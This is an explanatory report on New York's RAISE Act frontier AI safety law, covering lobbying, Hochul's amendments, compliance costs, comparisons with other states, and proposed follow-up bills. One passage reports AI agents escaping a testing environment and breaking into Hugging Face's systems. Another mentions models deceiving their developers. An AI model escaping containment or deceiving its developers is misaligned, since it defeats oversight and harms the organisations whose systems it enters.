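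The Justice Department intervened first in Colorado, where in April it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a state law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. Federal pressure may have contributed, though Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024 and had already tried to get it changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on 29 November, reviewed the year's federal moves and listed no suit against New York. The Justice Department may have more reason to bring one after the RAISE Act takes effect.

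Congress had not passed a preemption law by that date either. The White House published a legislative framework in March, and in July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that make up much of the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would allow state laws more protective than the federal one. It would also raise the minimum in other states, so companies would gain less by favoring them over New York.

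Democrats won both chambers in November, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Those majorities improve the prospects for a federal floor but fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a Trump veto.

### The money spent against the RAISE Act's sponsor

The industry lobbied against the RAISE Act before it campaigned against the Act's sponsor and author, Manhattan assemblyman Alex Bores. Tech:NYC urged Hochul to veto the bill in June 2025, but it welcomed the amended Act six months later. Bores said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling legislators to rally opposition to the bill.

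In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the network spent about $8 million against him. According to Newsday (2026), Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

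Other AI money supported him. Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, and other groups that favor safety rules spent $19 million on his behalf, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Estimates of AI groups' total spending in the race differ. Rogelberg's title gives $27 million, while the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* puts it at roughly $20 million.

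Bores lost the 23 June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent (City & State New York, 2026). It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because Lasher was the favorite and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and on election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

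Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that the industry will target them if they regulate AI without its input. The spending had no obvious effect on Hochul, who suggested a kill switch three months later.

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores shows how much some investors dislike laws like the RAISE Act. It is weaker evidence that they would take their business out of New York. Bores had promised to pursue AI regulation in Congress, so they had reason to oppose him wherever their companies were based.

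Anthropic, one of the companies the RAISE Act was written for, seems to want more laws like it, which weakens the claim that safety rules drive AI companies away. It has endorsed several California AI laws, and a group it backs spent heavily to elect the RAISE Act's author. Anthropic may have selfish reasons, since a large company that already publishes safety plans can comply with new rules more easily than a smaller rival.

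## The case that New York concedes too much to the industry

Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat who chairs the State Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, thinks New York has too few AI rules. In a 2025 New York State Senate release opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, she said that "big tech's influence has never been greater" and that companies put profit ahead of people's privacy. She still wanted more regulation ten months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In *New York still needs more AI regulation*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that it was up to the governor to sign the Legislature's bills on chatbots and data centers. She renewed her push for the data center bill on 10 November, the day Hochul launched the Binghamton center, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026).

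In 2024 Gonzalez sponsored a bill for strict oversight of how state agencies use AI. Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes that "largely gutted many of the regulations", according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again*. Even so, Gonzalez's 2025 release presented the 2024 law as a model for other states. A year after that law, Hochul signed another bill further limiting agencies' use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). Gonzalez's broader New York AI Act, which would require audits for bias and make companies liable for some harms, failed to pass in 2026.

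The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, made the same complaint more sharply in December 2025. Gounardes wrote that New York could lead or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted to ban state AI laws. Bores told Fox News that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy statehouses. Both men blamed lobbying and campaign money. For the honeytrap idea to hold, the state's own hopes for growth must also have weakened its rules.

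### How the RAISE Act changed

New York governors have unusual power over a bill after it passes. Hochul can send legislators her edits, known as a redline, and sign the original bill on condition that they amend it the following year. People in Albany call these later changes "chapter amendments".

The Legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. On 9 December, Gov. Kathy Hochul sent back a redline that crossed out the entire text. The replacement was nearly identical to SB 53, the AI safety law California had enacted that September, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One person who had seen the edits told Issie Lapowsky, reporting for the AI news site Transformer, that the governor's message was "Take it or leave it." Legislators still won back several provisions over the next ten days.

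Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, with a memo recording the deal. The agreed changes became law when she signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The table below compares the three versions. Its second column follows the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and its last column follows the New York State Senate text of the amendment. The column on Hochul's redline relies on Lapowsky and Dayen, of The American Prospect, who both spoke to people who had read it.

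| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Agreed in December, enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the redline |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output ("distillation") | Included if the computing cost over $5 million | No provision | No provision |
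| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if someone may die | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The release ban was the biggest loss. The June bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving a weapon of mass destruction or serious crimes by an AI model acting on its own. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Under the final law, a developer sets its own risk thresholds, publishes its plan and summarizes its test results when it releases a model. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its plan or misleading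 the public about it. A company that follows a lenient plan may therefore be less likely to be fined than one that breaks a strict plan.

The revenue test also matters because AI companies can raise billions of dollars and train powerful models before they sell much. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the story Hell Gate linked to, reported that the computing test would have reached Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. The final law still requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the clause on fines for failing to report names only the large ones.

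The amendment is stricter than the June bill in some places. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk to more than 50 people instead of at least 100. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. It also adds an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law, with power to write rules and charge developers for its costs.

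### Who asked for the changes

Much of the industry wanted no law. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul for a veto. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and nonprofits, told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block the release of the most advanced open source models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill's release ban would have been a particular problem for those models because developers cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

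Tech:NYC's role is less clear. Dayen reported that one of its representatives told The New York Times the group wanted the Act to look more like California's law. Hochul's redline did that, but Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and that the governor's proposal went further than the group had asked. If they are right, Hochul was not simply following the local trade group's wishes, and she may have chosen the California text because it was ready to use and large developers already had to follow it.

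The evidence is better on a few individual provisions. Berman and Oberfield wrote that Hochul herself pressed for much lower fines and that industry leaders helped limit the law to more serious incidents. The June bill required developers to report some events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law mostly requires reports only after death, injury or other serious harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The push for a 15-day reporting deadline failed. The revenue test came with the California text.

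Technology companies and investors lobbied heavily on AI regulation in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta were concentrating on bills like the RAISE Act. According to Lapowsky, a network of startups and investors backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, signed an investors' letter of concern about AI legislation (Aarons, Blau and colleagues, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*). Dayen reported that Conway and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

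Supporters of the bill gave Hochul money too. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had left the bill on her desk for months to collect from both sides. A spokesperson for the governor told Lapowsky, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that later spent millions to defeat Bores, released its first attack ad against him the same week as the redline. Bores took it as a warning to Hochul, saying its backers "want the governor to be intimidated". One of Lapowsky's sources had the same "gut reaction". The ad probably did not cause the redline, because Hochul must have been preparing a full rewrite for some time. The network's earlier promise to spend $100 million is a more plausible influence.

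### The sponsors' account and the governor's

After reaching a deal, the sponsors described it as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed the provisions that went beyond California's law: the new office, more detailed safety plans, the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred, and higher fines for repeat violations.

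Advocates also changed their tone. More than 150 parents sent Hochul a letter about the bill on 12 December, and on 15 December the Tech Oversight Project (2025) called on her to sign the Act "as passed by the legislature". By 20 December it was praising legislators who had "stood firm in support of basic AI safety standards".

The politicians' and campaigners' list of gains is accurate, although they have good reasons to call any signed bill a win and Bores was running for Congress. Most of what the sponsors recovered concerns what companies must tell the state and how soon, and they did not recover the power to stop a release.

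Hochul complained that the bill was not specific enough. That could explain removing a ban that depended on the word "unreasonable", but it does not explain proposing a 90 percent cut in the fine for a first violation or replacing 72 hours with 15 days, because the original figures were already specific.

Her argument for aligning the law with California's applies to more of the changes. Congress had passed no national standard, and her office said New York's approach "should be a model for the nation". Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC argued that matching California would "help create a de facto national standard". Other states and Congress would find it harder to ignore two large states with similar laws.

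Critics replied that SB 53 was meant as a minimum. Dayen wrote that California had weakened its own bill with input from OpenAI and other companies, so copying it would bring those concessions to New York. Wanting the two laws to match is not a reason to choose the weaker one as the model. Hochul could fairly answer that New York had no way to make California raise its standard. But she gave up exact alignment when she accepted the 72-hour deadline, and Tech:NYC still welcomed the result, which suggests there was room for at least some stricter rules.

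### How capture is supposed to work

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can be worth millions of dollars to the few companies it covers and almost nothing to any one voter, so the companies work much harder to influence it. Regulators may also come to share an industry's view of the world because they rely on it for information, advice and future jobs.

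AI companies can influence policy by deciding which problems officials talk about, funding campaigns and research, advising governments that lack technical staff, and hiring people from government or supplying people to it. Brennan (2024) told the City Council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* that some of this was already happening in New York. She spoke for the AI Now Institute, a research organization that wants to redirect the AI industry toward the public interest.

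Brennan's subject was MyCity, a website meant to bring all of the city's services together. Mayor Eric Adams had promised that city workers would build it, but the city signed more than 50 outside contracts, worth over $10 million in total. She thought the trouble began with companies' claims that AI would make government "efficient", which led officials to spend millions on their products. Each contract then left the city with less expertise of its own and a greater need for contractors.

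MyCity's chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's technology, wrongly told one user that it was legal to fire an employee for filing a sexual harassment complaint. When the city tried to learn what data the chatbot had been trained on, Microsoft answered that this was "proprietary to the vendor". Brennan urged the city to hire its own technologists and to refuse systems that can't be independently checked because of trade secrecy.

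This is good evidence of bad purchasing but weaker evidence of regulatory capture, since the city was Microsoft's customer, not its regulator. But trade secrecy can also weaken a regulator. The June version of the RAISE Act let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety plan on request, with only the redactions federal law required. The final law doesn't explicitly give officials that right, although the new office can write rules about sending it the plans.

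Funding ties can be awkward even when nobody intends them. In November 2025 the AI Alliance began running ads claiming that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth". Its members included New York University and Cornell, according to The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Both universities are founding members of Empire AI, the state's largest AI investment. The Verge thought they had joined the campaign inadvertently, and none of the universities it contacted replied. The amended Act exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, though the practical effect is probably small because the June bill already exempted universities' academic research.

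People who move from the industry into government do not always help the industry. Bores worked for Palantir before he wrote the RAISE Act, and one of Palantir's founders helped fund the campaign against him. His technical background made him a more capable critic. It will matter whether the new office's staff can question a developer's claims without the developer's help, and where they work after they leave.

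### Capture or ordinary compromise?

Governors often bargain over bills, and companies are entitled to argue their side. In an ordinary compromise, each side gets something and the governor's reasons fit the changes she makes. Under capture, the industry would repeatedly win on the points that burden it most, even where the public reasons are weak.

Hochul's record suggests she tends to compromise. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that she had used chapter amendments to rewrite bills more than any of her predecessors, so a rewrite alone does not show special treatment for AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that technology groups wanted her to veto bills on AI safety, health data and addictive social media in June 2025. That December she rejected a health-data bill but signed others regulating AI and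 social media.

The industry did well on the parts of the RAISE Act that could have hurt it most: the release ban, the size of the fines and the number of companies covered. It lost on the reporting deadline. This shows substantial influence over one law, which is not enough to establish a pattern. Some AI investors also did not act as if they had won. Leading the Future kept spending against Bores, and The American Prospect reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX had listed the Act as a business risk in its filings. Companies list many remote risks, so the filing is weaker evidence than the spending.

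Hochul's later record does not fit well with the claim that the industry captured her. By June 2026 she had made reining in Big Tech a theme of her reelection campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), and by September she was talking about a kill switch. The election may explain some of this. Now that she has won, her January proposals will be more informative. The 2025 concessions will look like a cautious first step if she restores a limit on releasing dangerous models, but the critics will have a stronger case if she addresses only toys and chatbots and leaves frontier developers alone.

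### The taxpayer's complaint

Some New Yorkers worry less about weak rules than about paying technology companies and getting little back. The best-known example is the "Buffalo Billion", an investment program that Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, announced in 2012. In its largest project, the state spent nearly $1 billion to build and equip a solar panel factory for SolarCity, which Tesla bought in 2016. Tesla said in 2024 that it would install a supercomputer at the same factory.

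The solar business fell well short of the original plans. Tesla faced penalties if it missed its hiring targets, and it eventually brought well over a thousand jobs to Buffalo, but many had nothing to do with solar panels, such as labeling data for its driver assistance software. The state's conditions secured jobs but not the industry it had paid for. The program also led to federal bid-rigging convictions, which were overturned after the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' legal theory in 2023.

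Empire AI carries less of this risk. Its computers serve universities, so the public gets research from them even if no company moves to Buffalo, and no single firm can leave with the benefits. But Hochul's promise of jobs from Empire AI is looser than Tesla's, which included a job target and a penalty for missing it.

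## Does the state's AI safety law give companies a reason to leave?

Some critics say the RAISE Act is heavy enough to drive AI companies out of New York, while others say Hochul weakened it too much. Under the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the main duties fall on a few large companies, repeat much of what California already requires, and mostly apply regardless of where a company has its offices.

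### The duties from January

The Act defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers includes affiliates' revenue and is based on the previous calendar year, so revenue in 2026 determines which companies have the fullest duties on the day the law takes effect. An AI lab with few sales of its own still counts as large if its corporate group's revenue is above the threshold.

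The law firm Davis Polk described the result as two tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers have these further duties, according to the New York State Senate text:

| Duty of a large developer | Who receives the information | Timing |
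|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, on the developer's website | Review every year, and publish any major change within 30 days |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Registration | DIGIT, which publishes a list of registered developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | DIGIT, in confidence | Every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT accepts |
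| Share of the cost of running DIGIT | Department of Financial Services | The Act sets no amount |

Registration is mostly paperwork. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to give its names, addresses and three contacts. It must also disclose its ownership, which is more sensitive. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. DIGIT must leave the contacts out of its published list, but the Act does not require it to leave out the owners. Some investors may object to that more than to any of the safety rules.

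A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it decides that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and DIGIT will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2028. Filing a report should therefore do little damage to a company's reputation.

The law will require companies to report few events. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, as Fox-Sowell reported in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If a similar escape in 2027 hurt nobody and did no catastrophic damage, the company might not have to report it.

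### Are the frameworks published or submitted?

Press accounts differ on what companies must do with their safety frameworks. Hell Gate's item of 11 November said companies will have to submit them to the state. Edwards wrote that companies must "report on their safety plans", and Spangler wrote that companies must publish the frameworks.

Spangler's version matches the statute. A large developer must publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and the Act itself does not require it to send a copy to the state. However, DIGIT can require this by rule, and it also decides what information developers must provide when they register. Hell Gate's version would become correct if DIGIT used either power to collect the frameworks.

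A developer can redact the published version of its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A rule on submission could give DIGIT the unredacted version, which would also be more useful to the Binghamton researchers who are due to assess the frameworks.

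Publishing a framework should cost the largest companies little, since the major developers already do so voluntarily, according to the Legislature's findings in the Act. But a company can no longer quietly drop a promise, because it has to follow its framework and publish its reasons for any major change. That limits what executives can do when a competitor is about to release a better model, which may matter more to them than the cost of writing the document.

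### Would moving offices help?

The final Act keeps the 2025 bill's scope almost word for word. It covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. Deploying a model means making it available for someone else to use, copy or build on, so closing a Manhattan office would not free a company from the Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* therefore addresses its advice to companies that "do business in New York", wherever they are based.

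No court has interpreted this clause because the law is not yet in force. A developer might argue that a model running on servers in Virginia is not "operating" in New York, but it would be harder to argue that a model with paying customers in Brooklyn is not "deployed" there.

The White House has objected to the law's reach, with an official telling Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". A state can dictate national policy only if its law reaches companies based elsewhere, and such a law gives companies little reason to leave, since it could still cover them after they moved. Critics can still hold both complaints, but if they are right that the Act reaches too far, it is less likely to drive companies away.

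Location does matter for models that a company has not released. On a plain reading, New York's Act does not cover a model that researchers build in San Francisco and only their colleagues there use. If some of those researchers worked in Manhattan, the model would be partly "developed" in New York, and the company would have to include it in its quarterly summaries to DIGIT. This is a reason to keep frontier research out of New York, but a weak one for a company based in California, because SB 53 requires similar summaries there.

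To escape the Act completely, a developer would have to stop building, running and offering its models in New York. The state makes up about 8 percent of the US economy. If a company with $500 million in revenue earned half of it in the United States, and New York's share of those sales matched its share of the economy, leaving would cost the company about $20 million a year in revenue, 20 times the maximum fine for a first violation. Blocking only New Yorkers would also be awkward, since many of the company's business customers elsewhere would have staff in the state.

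### How much compliance could cost

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for each later violation is 0.6 percent. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the same fines are 0.01 and 0.03 percent.

Ten violations, each with the maximum fine, would cost the smallest company in the top tier $28 million, or 5.6 percent of its revenue. The attorney general would have to win those penalties in court, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A company that fails to register faces a separate penalty from DIGIT of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus any fees it owes.

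DIGIT's fees are harder to predict. The Act splits the office's costs among the large developers "pro rata" but does not specify what the shares are based on. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, as much as a first fine. That would be hardest on the smallest company. If the shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the bill.

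Staff are probably the largest expense for a company that follows the rules. Ten additional lawyers and safety specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, and much of the work would also satisfy other states' requirements. A cost of that size would probably be small for the biggest companies but noticeable for one that has just passed $500 million in revenue. Such a company would gain more by staying under the revenue threshold than by moving to New Jersey.

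### What New York adds to California and Illinois

A developer that wants to avoid New York's rules has to consider what other states require. The March amendments did not fully align the RAISE Act with California's SB 53. An April alert on the Wiley law firm's site, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure".

| | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
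|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months |
| Registration and fees for the regulator | No | Yes |
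| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protections for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act itself |

The shorter reporting deadline is probably the hardest of New York's additions to meet. A company with 15 days to report can investigate first, but one with three days needs people on call who can recognize a reportable incident and send a first account while the facts are still unclear. The Act makes this easier by letting developers amend their reports later. A company that complies with SB 53 should already have part of such a system, because it needs a way to report the most urgent cases within a day.

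California's AI safety law is stricter than New York's on whistleblowers because it protects them from retaliation. New York's law has no such protections, though the state's attorney general runs an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

Illinois may become the most demanding of the three. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) noted that Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. New York only requires a developer to explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, and to disclose how much they were involved in testing each new model.

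A company that pulled out of New York would therefore avoid a registration form, a fee and a shorter deadline, but it would still have to do most of the same work for California and Illinois. Leaving is hard to justify on those grounds, because the company would also lose its New York customers.

The overlap could also shrink. DIGIT may accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. Developers would then follow the federal rules and send DIGIT copies of their reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies, so the state could start without a new law. Sharing alone would not free developers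 from filing in each state, but it could help states agree on one form.

### What AI companies have done in New York

The available evidence weakly suggests that companies are staying. In September 2026, nine months after Hochul signed the Act, a report by the New York City Public Advocate described the city as "poised to rival Silicon Valley". The report listed companies opening offices there but did not include lease dates or hiring plans.

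Those dates matter because a large company chooses its offices years ahead. Google, for example, opened its St. John's Terminal offices in Manhattan in February 2024, before the Legislature passed the Act. An office that opens in 2026 may reflect a decision made before anyone had heard of the bill. New leases signed after December 2025 would be better evidence of the Act's effect. Growth in research teams would be better still, because the Act's treatment of unreleased models gives companies a reason to put those teams elsewhere.

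The Public Advocate's count of startups is also weak evidence. Nearly all of them must have revenue far below $500 million, and most build on other companies' models instead of training their own frontier models. The Act places no direct duties on such companies. The number of startups could therefore grow even if the law were driving frontier developers away, or fall for reasons unrelated to the law.

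The Chamber of Progress's warning of an eviction notice was about the stricter 2025 bill, and SpaceX's risk disclosure is not a plan to leave. Critics would have much stronger evidence if a company moved its New York researchers out of the state and cited the Act as the reason.

Even with better data, it would be hard to isolate the law's effect. If AI hiring in New York grew by 20 percent in 2026, it might have grown by 25 percent without the law. Demand from banks, rents in San Francisco and the AI boom also affect hiring, and all of them kept changing after Hochul signed the Act. Companies also had a year to prepare, so anything they did in response to the law in 2026 was based on what they expected from it.

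Researchers usually estimate a law's effect by comparing the place that passed it with similar places that did not. California adopted nearly the same rules before New York, which weakens the obvious comparison with the San Francisco Bay Area. Massachusetts and Washington State might work better if they do not pass similar laws. Even then, the Act's main duties apply to only a few companies, and one firm's decision to open a large office could outweigh any effect of the law.

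### What happened to investment after Europe's data law

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a working paper first released in 2018, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made this kind of comparison for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. If deals in both regions had followed similar trends until then, a gap that opened afterward would be a sign of the law's effect.

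The study found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent and the amount raised in an average deal by about 40 percent after the GDPR took effect. It covered only the first months under the law, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American companies with European customers also had to follow the GDPR, so the United States is an imperfect comparison.

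The finding does count against the argument that New York's law puts local companies at no disadvantage because it applies to companies wherever they are based. The GDPR works the same way, so European startups could not escape it by moving to Boston and selling to Europeans from there, yet investment in Europe still seems to have fallen. One likely reason is that a young European company usually sells to Europeans first, while an American one can grow at home and deal with European rules later.

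The same thing is unlikely to happen to frontier developers under the RAISE Act. They release their models across the country and much of the world at once, so except for unreleased models, a developer in New York is no more exposed to the state's rules than one in Texas. The GDPR also covers companies of almost any size, including the startups that venture capitalists fund, and its largest fines reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a company at the RAISE Act's $500 million revenue threshold, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is about a twentieth of the GDPR's maximum.

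The Act could still affect startups indirectly if frontier developers delayed releasing models in New York or passed on their compliance costs. Those costs look too small to raise prices noticeably. Delays would be easy to notice after January, because New Yorkers would see other Americans using a model unavailable to them.

### Proposals that could change the answer

The kill switch Hochul suggested could burden companies more than anything now in the Act, depending on who would control it. Edwards described it as a way for "AI companies or the government" to turn off a model in an emergency. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already stop serving it, so a duty to keep that ability might require little more than planning and drills. If state officials could order a shutdown, companies would risk losing a product their customers rely on. A reliable switch may be impossible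 for models that anyone can download.

Companies might face similar rules outside New York. Governor Newsom has made similar proposals in California, and Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a federal version in July. Their bill would make developers keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system, Spangler reported. If California or Congress acted first, New York's requirement would add little. Executives of several major AI companies also called for an industrywide slowdown in September, so some of them may accept stronger controls, though a slowdown that binds every competitor is easier to accept than a rule from one state.

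A bill called the RAISE Act 2.0 would go further. Gounardes introduced it at the end of October with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. Fox-Sowell listed its main provisions:

- It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no products on sale.
- Examiners licensed by the state would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments.
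- Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research, where that was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.
- The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

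Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that independent examiners would need the same technical background as company researchers, so companies could not "run circles around them". He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

For most companies, the examiners would raise the cost of selling in New York without changing the value of an office there. But if the limit on computing power delayed a new model by three months, it could cost a leading developer far more than any fine in the present Act. New York probably could not enforce the limit on a training run in Texas by a company based in California, and developers would be likely to challenge it in court. If the state could enforce it only against companies with researchers or computers in New York, those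 companies would have a strong reason to move both.

The new definition of a covered developer raises the same issue, because a well-funded lab with no public product has no New York customers to lose. If the new bill keeps the present Act's scope, such a lab could avoid the law by doing all its work outside New York. The state's rules are therefore more likely to push companies out when they regulate how a model is built than when they regulate its sale.

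The Legislature's two-year session expires at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Hochul has promised her own AI proposals that month but has not committed to these provisions.

How the present law works will also depend on the people who run it. Marc Gilman, DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time hire, was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Companies then had about seven weeks to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the new enforcement unit, which was still hiring in mid-November.

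A small staff could make the law cheaper for companies, because officials who have to read every framework and incident report may have little time to investigate any of them. But it could leave developers waiting to learn what counts as a reportable incident when they have only 72 hours to decide. More staff would help, and the large developers would pay for them.

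## Can the testing center be independent?

DIGIT can ask the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) for help when its own staff is too small. The center will work with DIGIT at the state's request, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* described the center's researchers as evaluating AI systems as well as companies' safety frameworks.

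Anyone can read and criticize a published framework, but testing a model is harder because its developer usually decides how closely outsiders can examine it. A center that takes no company money could still see very little of the models it wants to test, and a center with excellent access could still need a company's permission to publish.

### The people and the research program

Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, lead the center as interim co-directors. Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, reported Wing's hope that the technology "will do no harm". In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for the center's leaders, but ten months later both leaders were temporary and had demanding jobs at private universities.

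Most of the center's scientists will apparently keep their present jobs, so the word "employ" in Hell Gate's item is misleading. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026) summarized Columbia's announcement that more than 80 researchers would work from their home institutions. The center also wants some scientists of its own, and Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* lists "recruiting and retaining top talent to Binghamton" among the center's main aims. The most likely arrangement is a small staff at Binghamton and a much larger group of affiliates whose own universities pay most of their salaries.

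This should help the center's independence. A tenured professor at Columbia does not rely on the center for a living, so a donor or a governor would find it hard to punish her for an unwelcome result. But she also has classes to teach and other research to finish.

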